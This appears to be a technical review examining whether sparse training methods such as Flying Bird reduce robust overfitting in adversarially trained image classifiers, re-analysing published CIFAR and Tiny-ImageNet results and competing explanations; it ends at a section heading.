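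A smaller drop in robust accuracy does not always bring an equal gain in final accuracy. At 80% sparsity, the random mask reduced the drop by 2.14 points but finished only 0.36 points above the dense network, because its peak accuracy was lower. Robust Bird at the same sparsity reduced the drop by 3.41 points and raised final accuracy by 2.49 points. None of these networks finished with robust accuracy as high as the 51.10% that the dense network reached at its best checkpoint.

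The advantage at the last checkpoint also holds under attacks other than PGD. Flying Bird+, starting from 80% sparsity, finished 2.5 points ahead of the dense network under AutoAttack. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method, its final accuracy was 73.83%, compared with 66.13% for the dense network. This margin is larger, but the attack as Chen's group configured it was much weaker than PGD-20, which reduced the dense network's accuracy to 43.61%.

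When tested on images perturbed to fool a different network, the dense network showed no robust overfitting. Its accuracy rose from 79.68% at its best checkpoint to 82.03% at the last one, and Flying Bird+ had nearly the same final accuracy, 81.90%.

### Percentages and percentage points

The abstract of *Sparsity Winning Twice* gives reductions of "34.44% and 4.02%" in the robust generalization gap and in robust overfitting. Both figures are percentage points, from Flying Bird+ at 80% initial sparsity on CIFAR-100:

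$$54.56 - 20.12 = 34.44, \qquad 7.31 - 3.29 = 4.02$$

The first subtraction compares the generalization gaps of the dense and sparse networks, and the second compares their best-to-final drops. In relative terms, sparsity reduces the gap by 63% and the drop by 55%, so the abstract makes the effect on overfitting look much smaller than it was. The same sentence in the abstract also gives savings in computation, which are relative reductions.

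Two other passages in the paper are easy to misread. The introduction describes the generalization gap as shrinking from 28.00–63.18% to 4.43–34.44%, but the second range is the size of the reductions. At 80% sparsity, the remaining gaps ran from 13.24 to 48.19 points. The results section says Robust Bird reduced overfitting on CIFAR-10 by 2.53 to 4.08 points, but those are the drops that remained. The actual reductions were 4.96 and 3.41 points.

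### Other datasets and another architecture

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet with smaller images. They also trained VGG-16, an older convolutional network without the shortcut connections of a ResNet. All the sparse networks below have 80% sparsity, though for Flying Bird+ this is only the starting value. The results are in the same format as before.

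| Network and dataset | Dense | Robust Bird | Flying Bird | Flying Bird+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 43.61 (7.49) | 46.10 (4.08) | 46.37 (5.25) | 47.51 (4.19) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 19.62 (7.31) | 20.82 (4.72) | 22.00 (4.64) | 23.37 (3.29) |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 15.76 (5.08) | 16.45 (3.13) | 19.00 (1.34) | 19.11 (1.25) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 42.73 (5.60) | 41.66 (6.03) | 44.65 (3.78) | 45.24 (3.01) |
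| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 18.06 (4.70) | 17.48 (5.98) | 17.96 (4.79) | 19.02 (3.90) |

With ResNet-18, sparsity also helped on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, Flying Bird+ raised final accuracy by 3.75 points over the dense network's 19.62%, a large improvement. On Tiny-ImageNet, Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ each removed about three-quarters of the drop in accuracy. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-100, final accuracy improved further, to 24.16% for Flying Bird+ and 22.96% for Robust Bird.

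On VGG-16, however, Robust Bird at 80% sparsity finished less robust than the dense network on both CIFAR datasets, and its drop in robustness was larger. Chen's group still present these results as evidence that both their static and dynamic methods are effective remedies for robust overfitting.

On CIFAR-100, all seven fixed masks at 80% sparsity ended with lower robust test accuracy than the dense VGG-16. Their robust accuracy also dropped more, by between 5.35 points (SynFlow) and 6.66 points (one-shot magnitude pruning), compared with 4.70 for the dense network. Yet their robust generalization gaps were 10 to 23 points narrower, so the gap alone would make these less robust networks look like an improvement.

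Higher sparsity helped some of the methods. At 90% sparsity, SNIP finished at 20.30% with a drop of 2.62 points, about as good as Flying Bird+, which finished at 20.34% with a drop of 2.97 points. Robust Bird also moved ahead of the dense network, finishing at 19.19%. But a random mask, GraSP and one-shot magnitude pruning still finished behind the dense network, and Flying Bird's drop was 4.73 points, almost the same as without sparsity.

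### How sparse the network has to be

Moderate sparsity did little on CIFAR-10. The table follows Flying Bird+ on a ResNet-18 as its initial sparsity rises.

| Initial sparsity | Final robust accuracy (%) | Best-to-final drop |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 43.61 | 7.49 |
| 40% | 43.45 | 7.80 |
| 60% | 44.95 | 6.28 |
| 80% | 47.51 | 4.19 |
| 90% | 49.27 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 48.84 | 0.53 |

At 40% sparsity, the drop in robust accuracy was 0.31 points larger than for the dense network, a difference that could be noise. The generalization gap still narrowed by 4.44 points. Flying Bird+ also prunes weights during training, so these networks finished sparser than labeled. Plain Flying Bird, which stays at its stated sparsity, showed no benefit even at 60%, finishing at 43.58% robust accuracy after a drop of 7.62 points. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from raising sparsity above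 60%, and much of it from going beyond 80%.

On CIFAR-100 the change was more gradual. A ResNet-18 trained with Flying Bird+ finished with 20.48% robust accuracy at 40% sparsity and 21.38% at 60%, compared with 19.62% for the dense network. With VGG-16, both versions of Flying Bird had drops of 5.02 to 5.99 points at 40% and 60% sparsity, all larger than the dense network's.

On CIFAR-10, the drop kept shrinking at the highest sparsity, but final accuracy stopped rising. Flying Bird+ finished 0.43 points lower when starting from 95% sparsity than from 90%. A very sparse network can therefore have almost no robust overfitting and still finish training slightly less accurate than one that overfits a little.

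### Does rewiring help at the last checkpoint?

At 80% sparsity on CIFAR-10, plain Flying Bird had lower robust accuracy at the final checkpoint than the fixed masks from SNIP, SynFlow and Ideal Gas Quotas, though only by 0.07 to 0.54 points. This contradicts Chen and colleagues' statement that both Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ have higher robust accuracy than every other method at the best and final checkpoints.

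Ideal Gas Quotas is the most useful comparison because Flying Bird starts from the same kind of mask and then rewires it. The table gives the final robust accuracy of both, in percent.

| Network and dataset | Fixed mask, 80% | Flying Bird, 80% | Fixed mask, 90% | Flying Bird, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.74 | 46.37 | 48.05 | 48.10 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 23.07 | 22.00 | 24.87 | 23.57 |
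| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 44.25 | 44.65 | 45.12 | 45.55 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 17.44 | 17.96 | 18.56 | 18.86 |

Rewiring helped VGG-16 by about half a point and hurt ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 by more than a point. Over the eight pairs, Flying Bird finished 0.13 points lower on average, a difference too small to distinguish from the likely noise. In one more pair, at 95% sparsity on CIFAR-10, Flying Bird finished 0.90 points ahead, so rewiring may become more useful when very few connections remain.

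Layer densities mattered much more. On CIFAR-10 at 80% sparsity, the ordinary random mask finished at 43.97% and the random mask with Ideal Gas Quotas at 46.74%. Neither method uses the data or the trained weights to choose which connections to keep, so the better allocation across layers probably accounts for most of the 2.77-point difference.

Flying Bird+ finished ahead of Flying Bird in all eight of these settings, but it also ended with fewer weights. Judging by its operation counts, a Flying Bird+ network that started at 80% sparsity ended at roughly 89% to 92%, depending on the architecture and dataset, so a fixed mask at 90% is a fairer comparison. Against Ideal Gas Quotas at that level, Flying Bird+ was 0.54 points behind with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 1.50 behind on CIFAR-100. With VGG-16, it was 0.12 points ahead on CIFAR-10 and 0.46 ahead on CIFAR-100.

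Flying Bird+'s CIFAR-10 result from a starting sparsity of 90% is more convincing. The network probably ended near 95% sparsity, and its robust accuracy of 49.27% is 0.81 points higher than plain Flying Bird's at 95% and 1.05 points higher than that of SynFlow, the best fixed mask. However, this is a single run, and Flying Bird+ is the only one of these methods that uses the validation images to adjust the network.

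Tiny-ImageNet may be an exception to rewiring's weak results, since Flying Bird finished 2.55 points ahead of Robust Bird there. But Robust Bird is the only fixed mask in the Tiny-ImageNet results, and it represents fixed masks poorly. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity, it finished 2.25 points below Ideal Gas Quotas, another fixed mask.

### The Wide ResNet result

The clearest failure is on the largest network, WideResNet-34-10. It has 34 layers, each ten times the standard width, and about 46 million weights, roughly four times as many as ResNet-18. Chen and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and got the following results.

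| Network | Final robust accuracy (%) | Best-to-final drop |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 46.83 | 7.90 |
| Flying Bird, 80% | 46.79 | 8.55 |
| Flying Bird+, from 80% | 46.82 | 8.52 |
| Flying Bird, 90% | 46.16 | 8.11 |
| Flying Bird+, from 90% | 46.91 | 7.33 |

Three of the four sparse networks had larger drops than the dense one. Final accuracy barely changed, except that Flying Bird at 90% lost 0.67 points. In discussing this experiment, Chen's group emphasize that the generalization gap narrowed by up to 13.14 points while accuracy stayed comparable. They do not discuss the drops, which show that the narrower gap did not improve robustness on test images at the end of training.

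Someone who wants high robustness would choose a wide network. The dense Wide ResNet finished 3.22 points above the dense ResNet-18, and the sparse methods did not improve on that result.

One possible explanation is that the number of weights left matters more than the percentage removed. At 90% sparsity, the Wide ResNet keeps about 4.6 million weights. A ResNet-18 keeps about as many at 60% sparsity, where Flying Bird didn't reduce the drop either. The Wide ResNet would need nearly 98% sparsity to get down to the 1.1 million weights that a ResNet-18 keeps at 90%. Chen's group do not report results for a Wide ResNet that sparse, so this explanation is untested.

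Fewer weights also don't always mean less overfitting. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width factor of a dense Wide ResNet from 10 to 20, its final robust error fell from 51.4% to 48.8%, and the rise in error between its best and final checkpoints fell from 8.2 to 7.0 points. They connect this with double descent, in which test performance gets worse as a model grows, then improves as it grows further.

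### Evidence from other groups

No one seems to have independently replicated the central experiment, which trains a dense network and a Flying Bird network side by side and reports the best and final robust accuracy of each. Piras and colleagues came closest in their survey, for which they used the available code to train new Robust Bird and Flying Bird networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then attacked them with AutoAttack. Their results confirm that others can train robust networks with both methods. But the survey gives only one robust accuracy per network, so it cannot show how much robustness any of them lost late in training.

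Their results give another reason to be careful with single runs. On SVHN, a ResNet-18 trained with Flying Bird had a robust accuracy of 39.81% at 90% sparsity, 47.43% at 95% and 41.80% at 99%. There is no obvious reason why 95% should be so much better than the levels on either side. Piras and colleagues had to extend the code to SVHN themselves, which may have contributed to the uneven results.

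Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the broader idea separately in *Are Sparse Neural Networks Better Hard Sample Learners?* Their group has no members in common with Chen's, but it includes Decebal Mocanu, who co-invented SET, one of the methods tested. Xiao's group trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with the same perturbation size, learning-rate schedule and PGD-20 test as Chen's group.

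They did not use Robust Bird or Flying Bird. Besides SET and SNIP, they tried three methods that start from a dense network:

- Gradual magnitude pruning removes small weights in stages, between 10% and 80% of the way through training.
- Their lottery-ticket method prunes a trained network once, resets the remaining weights to their initial values and trains again.
- Magnitude pruning after training also prunes once, but it continues from the trained weights.

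At 90% sparsity, most of the sparse networks roughly matched the dense network's clean accuracy and had higher robust accuracy. SET did slightly better than the others. On CIFAR-100, the lottery-ticket method and pruning after training had somewhat lower robust accuracy than the other sparse methods. Chen and colleagues found something similar on the same network and dataset. One-shot magnitude pruning finished at 21.38% robust accuracy and SNIP at 24.46%. A mask from a fully trained dense network seems to be a poor choice here, despite the extra training it requires.

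Xiao and colleagues then trained on a random half of the images, which should make overfitting worse. The networks at 90% sparsity again had higher robust accuracy than the dense network, and in most cases a higher sum of clean and robust accuracy.

This evidence from different sparse methods is decent support for the claim that sparse networks are more robust than dense ones at the end of training. It is weaker support for the claim that sparsity reduces robust overfitting, because Xiao and colleagues evaluated only the last checkpoint. A sparse network could have ended up more robust by losing less robustness during training or by being more robust throughout. Xiao and colleagues also present their adversarial results in bar charts without numerical values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. They repeated their experiments on blurred and noisy images three times but describe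 no repeats for the adversarial ones.

In their work on blurred and noisy images, a fixed random mask that kept more connections in the early layers did better than one with equal overall sparsity but uniform density across layers. That fits the large difference between the two kinds of random mask in the CIFAR-10 results of Chen's group.

*Balance is Essence* (2023) proposes speeding up sparse training by correcting each gradient with a weighted older one, and uses the Bayesian method of Özdenizci and Legenstein as a baseline. When that baseline was used for adversarial training of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, robust accuracy fell from 46.5% at epoch 140 to 43.3% at epoch 200. So a network with only a tenth of its weights can still lose at least three points late in training. At 99% sparsity, robust accuracy rose from 40.8% to 42.2% over the same period, but stayed below the final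 accuracy at 90% sparsity.

The training objective also made a difference. With TRADES in place of standard adversarial training, the accuracy of the network at 90% sparsity rose from 45.1% to 47.2% between the same two epochs. *Balance is Essence* does not include a dense network for comparison in these experiments. It also reports accuracy at only a few epochs, so the true peaks may have been higher.

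## Why would removing weights reduce robust overfitting?

A sparse network may have too few weights to memorise its training images. Sparse training might also find a better pattern of connections, or end in a flatter part of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights barely change the loss. Chen and colleagues draw on all three explanations. Their results suggest that limited capacity accounts for most of the reduction in robust overfitting, while the pattern of connections mainly affects how robust the network is throughout training. The evidence for the flatness explanation is much weaker.

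There is no settled theory of robust overfitting to support these explanations. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites recent accounts based on training stability, how training unfolds over time, and the complexity of what the network learns.

### Less room to memorise

If sparse networks memorise less, they should fit the perturbed training images less well. Chen and colleagues plot robust training accuracy for some of their CIFAR-10 networks but leave it out of their tables. Adding the robust generalization gap to robust test accuracy recovers it:

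$$A_{\text{train}} = A_{\text{test}} + \text{gap}$$

Adding the gap between training and test accuracy to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy only if both numbers come from the same checkpoint. Chen et al. don't say which checkpoint they used for the gap, but it was probably the final one. For the dense Wide ResNet, adding the gap of 52.60 points to the best test accuracy would give an impossible training accuracy of 107%, while adding it to the final test accuracy gives 99.4%.

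The table splits each reduction in the gap into two parts, using this sum. Accuracies are in percent, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

| Dense network compared with Flying Bird+ | Training accuracy, dense | Training accuracy, sparse | Reduction in gap | From lower training accuracy | From higher test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, from 90% sparsity | 82.43 | 64.43 | 23.66 | 18.00 | 5.66 |
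| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100, from 80% | 74.18 | 43.49 | 34.44 | 30.69 | 3.75 |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet, from 80% | 52.60 | 32.35 | 23.60 | 20.25 | 3.35 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10, from 80% | 99.43 | 93.55 | 5.87 | 5.88 | −0.01 |

On CIFAR-10, about three-quarters of the reduction in the robust generalization gap came from fitting the training images less well. On CIFAR-100, the share was 89%. The 34.44-point reduction in the abstract is the CIFAR-100 result, and only 3.75 of those points came from improvement on new images, so it is a poor measure of how much more robust the network became.

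Still, the memorisation explanation predicts this combination of lower training accuracy and higher test accuracy. Training accuracy and the best-to-final drop also both decrease as sparsity rises, as the table shows for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with fixed SynFlow masks.

| Sparsity | Final robust training accuracy (%) | Final robust test accuracy (%) | Best-to-final drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 82.43 | 43.61 | 7.49 |
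| 80% | 71.57 | 46.91 | 4.26 |
| 90% | 62.70 | 48.02 | 2.06 |
| 95% | 56.47 | 48.22 | 0.71 |

Capacity may also explain why sparsity failed to reduce the drop on the Wide ResNet. At 80% sparsity, that network still fit about 93.6% of its attacked training images. Chen's group report reducing the gap for a Wide ResNet by at most 13.14 points, which still implies a training accuracy of about 86%, higher than the dense ResNet-18's. None of these networks was sparse enough to have much trouble memorising its training images.

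Recent results on individual test images also fit this explanation. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* examines the images that a network classified robustly at its best checkpoint but not at its last. The network at the last checkpoint still classified them correctly without an attack, but a small perturbation was now enough to change its answer. The paper attributes this to the network memorising noise in the training images, which an attacker can exploit, while keeping the useful features it has learned. A sparse network has less room to memorise noise, so it should lose robustness on fewer images. Chen and colleagues did not track individual images, so no one knows whether this happened in their sparse networks.

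### Where capacity falls short

Capacity does not seem to be the whole explanation for robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found it at every network width, and the widest network did not overfit the most. As the networks grew, the second improvement in the double-descent curve began well before they could fit all the attacked training images. They concluded that training longer and adding weights have separate effects, even though both are often described as making a model more complex.

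These results may be compatible with a weaker version of the capacity explanation. A dense ResNet-18 fits about 82% of its attacked training images and a dense Wide ResNet over 99%, yet their drops are similar (7.49 and 7.90 points). Once a network can memorise nearly everything, extra weights add little memorisation and may help in other ways. Removing weights would then reduce robust overfitting only when it leaves the network too small to fit much of the training set. A result from Rice's group also supports this version. When they trained with TRADES for only 100 epochs, a Wide ResNet lost robustness late in training and a ResNet-18 did not, which they attribute to the short schedule combined with the smaller network's limited capacity.

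Rice and colleagues also tried an $\ell_1$ penalty, which adds a constant multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss. This is a softer form of sparsity because it pushes many weights towards zero. They tested four strengths on a ResNet-18. With the best one, robust error rose from 48.6% at the best checkpoint to 53.0% at the end of training, whereas early stopping without the penalty gave 46.9%. The two strongest penalties closed the gap between training and test error, but only by making the network perform badly on both.

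This experiment shows that restricting the weights does not automatically improve robustness. But it is a loose test of sparse training, because the penalty shrinks all the weights, including the useful ones, while a mask leaves the remaining weights free to grow. Rice's group also don't report how many weights ended up near zero.

The capacity explanation fits the larger drops of the fixed masks on VGG-16 with CIFAR-100 less well, because those masks also lowered training accuracy. SNIP at 80% sparsity reduced training accuracy from 81.2% to 58.3%, yet its drop was 0.81 points larger than the dense network's. At 90% sparsity, training accuracy fell to 40.3% and the drop was smaller than the dense network's. Training accuracy may therefore have to fall quite far before robust overfitting decreases, and how far seems to depend on the network and the dataset.

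Changing the training objective may also prevent robust overfitting without making the network smaller. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual min-max formulation, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the network minimizes. That loss is only a stand-in for classification error, so the perturbation that maximizes it may not be the one most likely to cause a mistake. The paper instead gives the attacker a separate objective based on the classification margin, the difference between the scores of the correct class and a wrong one. This change reportedly eliminates robust overfitting. If that result holds up, spare capacity is not enough to cause robust overfitting, though it may be necessary.

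### What pruning does when some labels are wrong

Experiments in ordinary training can test the memorisation explanation more directly, because researchers can put wrong labels in the training set and see whether the network learns them. These experiments are relevant to adversarial training because one account of robust overfitting that Wei and colleagues cite treats it as a form of label noise. An attack can push an image towards another class, but the training algorithm keeps the original label, so some perturbed images may have labels that no longer fit them well.

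*Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) studied iterative pruning, which trains a network, removes some of its smallest weights, resets the learning rate and trains again, repeating until the network reaches the desired sparsity. Pruned networks therefore get much more training than the dense network they started from. To separate the effect of extra training from that of removing weights, Jin and colleagues gave dense networks the same extra training without pruning them.

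With correct labels, the extra training was enough for a dense VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to match every pruned version that kept more than 1% of its weights. When some labels were wrong, dense training did worse than pruning on 9 of 13 benchmarks, in one case by 34.2 points of test error. For VGG-16, pruning to the best sparsity reduced test error by 5.2 points when 15% of the labels were wrong and by 34.6 points when 60% were.

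Pruning helped under label noise because the pruned networks learned the correct labels but did not fit many of the wrong ones. Their training loss was 1.38 to 2.97 higher on wrong labels than on correct ones. The dense VGG-16 fit both almost equally well, with a difference of only 0.03 to 0.13. Narrower dense networks came within 2.1 points of the pruned networks' test error, so the benefit seems to come mostly from having fewer weights.

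The results of Chen's group look more like the case with wrong labels. Their sparse networks have lower training accuracy than the dense one. Flying Bird trains for the same 200 epochs as the dense network, so extra training cannot explain its results. A useful next experiment would add wrong labels to adversarial training and check whether sparse networks fail to learn them there too.

Moderate sparsity can also make overfitting worse. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, pruned networks in steps of 20% of the remaining weights, after replacing 20%, 40% or 80% of the training labels with wrong ones. They describe four phases as sparsity rises:

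- In the light phase, the network has so many spare weights that pruning changes little.
- In the critical phase, training accuracy is about to fall, and test accuracy gets worse before it starts to recover.
- In the sweet phase, the network can no longer memorise the wrong labels, and test accuracy rises well above its earlier low.
- In the collapsed phase, too few weights remain to learn even the useful patterns.

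He et al. found this curve with several architectures and pruning methods, including random pruning. They ran each experiment three or five times. More label noise moved the sweet phase to higher sparsity, because the network had to lose more weights before it stopped learning the wrong labels.

VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 shows a similar curve in adversarial training. The best-to-final drop was 4.70 points for the dense network. With Flying Bird+, it rose to 5.31 at 40% initial sparsity and 5.70 at 60%, then fell to 3.90 at 80% and 2.97 at 90%. The match is inexact because training accuracy had already fallen by 14 points at 40% sparsity, whereas it should have barely changed in the critical phase. Each result also comes from a single run. Still, the curve makes it less surprising that sparsity sometimes worsens robust overfitting, and suggests that no single sparsity level will suit every network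 and dataset.

### Does the pattern of connections matter?

Chen and colleagues tested whether the pattern of the remaining weights matters, or only their number, with two controls: the small dense network, which has as many weights as the sparse networks keep, and the ordinary random mask. The table compares them with other methods on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity. All but the last two columns are in percent. The training accuracies are again the final test accuracy plus the gap, and the last column gives the operations needed to classify an image as a share of the full ResNet-18's.

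| Network | Training accuracy, final | Test accuracy, best | Test accuracy, final | Drop, in points | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 59.34 | 46.81 | 45.48 | 1.33 | 3% |
| Random mask | 60.08 | 47.09 | 44.97 | 2.12 | 10% |
| Ideal Gas Quotas | 64.00 | 49.74 | 48.05 | 1.69 | 18% |
| SNIP | 64.05 | 49.49 | 47.85 | 1.64 | 20% |
| SynFlow | 62.70 | 50.08 | 48.02 | 2.06 | 20% |
| Flying Bird | 68.17 | 50.97 | 48.10 | 2.87 | 18% |

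Chen's group conclude from the poor results of the controls that the pattern of connections matters as well as the reduction in capacity. This is right for accuracy, since SNIP, SynFlow and Flying Bird all finished between 2.4 and 3.1 points above the two controls. But they were ahead by a similar or larger margin at the best checkpoint, before most of the robust overfitting had happened. The small dense network then lost the least accuracy, and Flying Bird lost the most. At this sparsity, a better pattern makes the network more robust throughout training but doesn't reduce how much robustness it loses at the end.

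At 80% sparsity, the pattern may also affect the drop. The small dense network lost 4.86 points and the random mask 5.35, compared with 4.02 for SNIP and 4.26 for SynFlow. Flying Bird lost 5.25, so rewiring the network brought no such benefit.

SNIP, SynFlow and Flying Bird fit the training images better than the controls did and were also more accurate on the test images, so these better sparsity patterns don't work by preventing memorisation. They seem to make better use of the same number of weights.

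On CIFAR-100 at 80% sparsity, the small dense network, SynFlow and Flying Bird+ fit the training images about equally well, with robust training accuracies of 43.8%, 43.8% and 43.5%. Late in training, their robust test accuracy fell by 2.57, 2.79 and 3.29 points, far less than the full network's 7.31. The small dense network finished with a robust test accuracy of 21.83%, compared with 23.52% for SynFlow and 23.37% for Flying Bird+. This again suggests that the loss of robustness late in training depends mostly on how closely the network fits the training images, while how much of what it learns carries over to new images depends on which weights are removed.

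"Pattern" here mostly means how many connections each layer keeps, since Ideal Gas Quotas, which controls only the layer densities, did about as well as SynFlow and Flying Bird. But Ideal Gas Quotas uses 18% of the dense network's operations with 10% of its weights, so it must keep more of the early-layer connections, which require more computation. Some of the benefit attributed to the pattern could therefore come from doing more computation per image. Flying Bird+ is a counterexample, because when it started from 90% sparsity, it had the highest final accuracy, 49.27%, despite ending with under 9% of the dense network's operations.

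He et al. also found a reason to doubt the lottery ticket hypothesis, on which Robust Bird builds. In their experiments with wrong labels, pruned networks sometimes did much better with new random weights than with their original ones.

### Flat loss surfaces

The flatness explanation assumes that a network should generalize better if its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. The loss is a somewhat different function of the weights on new images than on training images. If the training loss is flat around the learned weights, a small shift between the two functions raises the loss on new images less. Many remedies for robust overfitting, including weight averaging and training with perturbed weights, are meant to flatten the loss surface.

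A theory summarised in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness methods, gives a reason why adversarial training may need such help. For an ordinary smooth loss, a small change in the weights produces a small change in the gradient. In adversarial training, a small change in the weights can also switch the worst perturbation from one direction to a quite different one, and the gradient then jumps. The theory allows for these jumps with a constant $\eta$:

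$$\|\nabla_\theta f(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta f(\theta_2)\| \le \beta\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + \eta$$

Here $f$ is the adversarial loss on one example, and $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are two settings of the weights. With $\eta = 0$, this is the usual definition of a smooth function. When $\eta$ is positive, the bound on the generalization gap includes a term proportional to $\eta$, and the theorists attribute robust overfitting to that term. A mask could help if it made the jumps smaller, but Chen and colleagues did not measure them.

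Chen's group instead offer plots of the loss surface. Such a plot typically starts at the trained weights $\theta$, picks two directions $u$ and $v$, and shows the loss at $\theta + a u + b v$ over a grid of $a$ and $b$ values. They report that the surface around Flying Bird and Flying Bird+ at 90% sparsity is much flatter than around the dense network. They also plot the surface around Robust Bird before adversarial training and find it flatter than around either the dense network or a randomly pruned one, which they suggest makes Robust Bird a better starting point.

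Such plots can reveal large differences, like a sharp ridge close to the trained weights. But each plot shows only two directions out of millions, and its appearance depends on how those directions are chosen and scaled. For example, ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten doesn't change a ReLU network's predictions. The rescaling does make the network look sharper in some directions and flatter in others.

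Comparing networks of different sparsity adds another problem. Near a minimum, moving the weights by a small random step $\delta$, with independent entries of variance $\sigma^2$, raises the loss on average by about

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+\delta) - L(\theta)\big] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \sum_i H_{ii}$$

where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to weight $i$. A mask at 90% sparsity removes nine-tenths of the terms in the sum. The sparse network can therefore look flatter even if each remaining weight is just as sensitive as before. Scaling all steps to the same length would avoid this particular problem, but Chen's group don't say how they scaled theirs. He and colleagues likewise warn that comparing flatness across sparsity levels may be unfair.

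Some of the plots may show how the loss changes with the input image rather than with the weights. For their plots of Robust Bird, Chen's group credit a method from Engstrom and colleagues, who varied the image and kept the weights fixed. If a surface is flat in that sense, small changes to the image barely affect the loss, which is close to the definition of robustness. Flatness would then confirm that a network is robust without explaining why. Those plots also show networks at 30% sparsity, whereas on CIFAR-10 even 40% sparsity did not reduce the drop. If Robust Bird is already flatter at 30%, flatness alone can't explain why the benefit appears only at much higher sparsity.

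He et al. tested whether sparse networks lie in flat minima without comparing parameter spaces of different sizes. They trained sparse ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, then restored the missing weights at zero and trained the full network for another 160 epochs at a low learning rate. If the sparse network had been in a wide valley of the full loss surface, the restored network should have stayed nearby and kept its test accuracy. Instead, it moved away and overfit badly. The training loss fell steadily along a straight line from the sparse weights to the new ones, so no barrier separated them. The restored networks also ended in sharper minima than networks that had been dense throughout.

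This is good evidence against flatness as the cause of the benefit in ordinary training with wrong labels. It may not carry over to adversarial training, where the loss surface is different. He's group prefer an explanation based on learning distance, the Euclidean distance between a network's initial and final weights:

$$d = \|\theta_{\text{final}} - \theta_{\text{initial}}\|_2$$

In their experiments, as sparsity varied, the network's distance from its starting point tracked test accuracy more closely than flatness did. They suggest that a mask keeps the network near its starting point, in places that a dense network would pass through and leave. If the same is true in adversarial training, sparsity would work partly like early stopping, which also limits how far the weights move. The evidence is only a correlation, and masking changes the distance directly by limiting how many weights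 can move.

### Sensitivity to changes in the image

Dynamic sparse training can also change which features of an image a network relies on. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, the sparse networks' advantage on corrupted images was usually small. For example, RigL at 40% sparsity raised a ResNet-34's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 51.65% to 52.56%, and RigL at 10% sparsity raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet images from 38.38% to 38.70%.

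To look for a cause, the researchers filtered the test images. Removing high frequencies, which carry fine detail, hurt the sparse networks less than the dense ones, while removing low frequencies hurt both about equally. The sparse networks apparently depended less on fine detail. Many kinds of image noise are also strongest at high frequencies.

Less reliance on fine detail might also help against adversarial perturbations, but the experiments did not include adversarial perturbations. The two benefits probably have different causes, because corruption robustness improved mainly between 10% and 50% sparsity, while robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 hardly changed until sparsity passed 60%.

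Theory also suggests that some forms of sparsity make networks easier to attack. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that can be compressed by removing whole neurons or by replacing a weight matrix with one of lower rank. In these networks, a few neurons or directions carry most of the total weight, so an attacker can have a much larger effect by pushing the image along one of those directions.

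For low-rank compression, the argument concerns the singular values of a layer's weight matrix $W$, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. Suppose the $k$ largest singular values make up a share $1-\epsilon$ of the sum of all $h$ of them, and the $k$-th is $(1-\beta)$ times the largest, $\sigma_1$. Then the top $k$ add up to at least $k(1-\beta)\sigma_1$. The sum of all $h$ is at most $\sqrt{h}\,\|W\|_F$, where $\|W\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Combining the two gives

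$$\sigma_1 \le \frac{1-\epsilon}{1-\beta} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\, \|W\|_F$$

As $k$ shrinks, the layer can scale an input by a larger factor even if the overall size of its weights stays the same. For instance, a matrix with $\|W\|_F = 1$ and 100 equal singular values scales every input by 0.1. If only four singular values are nonzero and they are equal, each is 0.5, so a perturbation in one of those four directions is scaled by five times as much.

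Barsbey's group tested the mechanism on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, adding a penalty that favours low rank while holding $\|W\|_F$ constant. As the penalty increased, robust accuracy fell, and the attacks aligned more closely with the dominant directions and shifted the network's internal representation further. The group found the same loss of robustness in larger networks, including a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10.

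The theory does not directly contradict the results of Chen's group, whose masks remove individual weights, because scattered zeros need not concentrate a layer's effect in a few directions. But rewiring may not leave the zeros scattered. In a ResNet-34 at 50% sparsity, *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* found that the missing weights clustered around particular input and output channels. The dense network's small weights were similarly clustered in some channels, so it is unclear how much rewiring contributed to the pattern. If Flying Bird concentrates its connections more strongly at 90% or 95% sparsity, it could create the sensitive directions that Barsbey and colleagues describe.

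Their experiments used validation data to choose when to stop training, so they can't show whether such directions affect robust overfitting. A network with a few sensitive directions could be less robust at its best checkpoint and still lose less robustness as training continues.

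## Does a sparse network beat a dense one that is stopped early?

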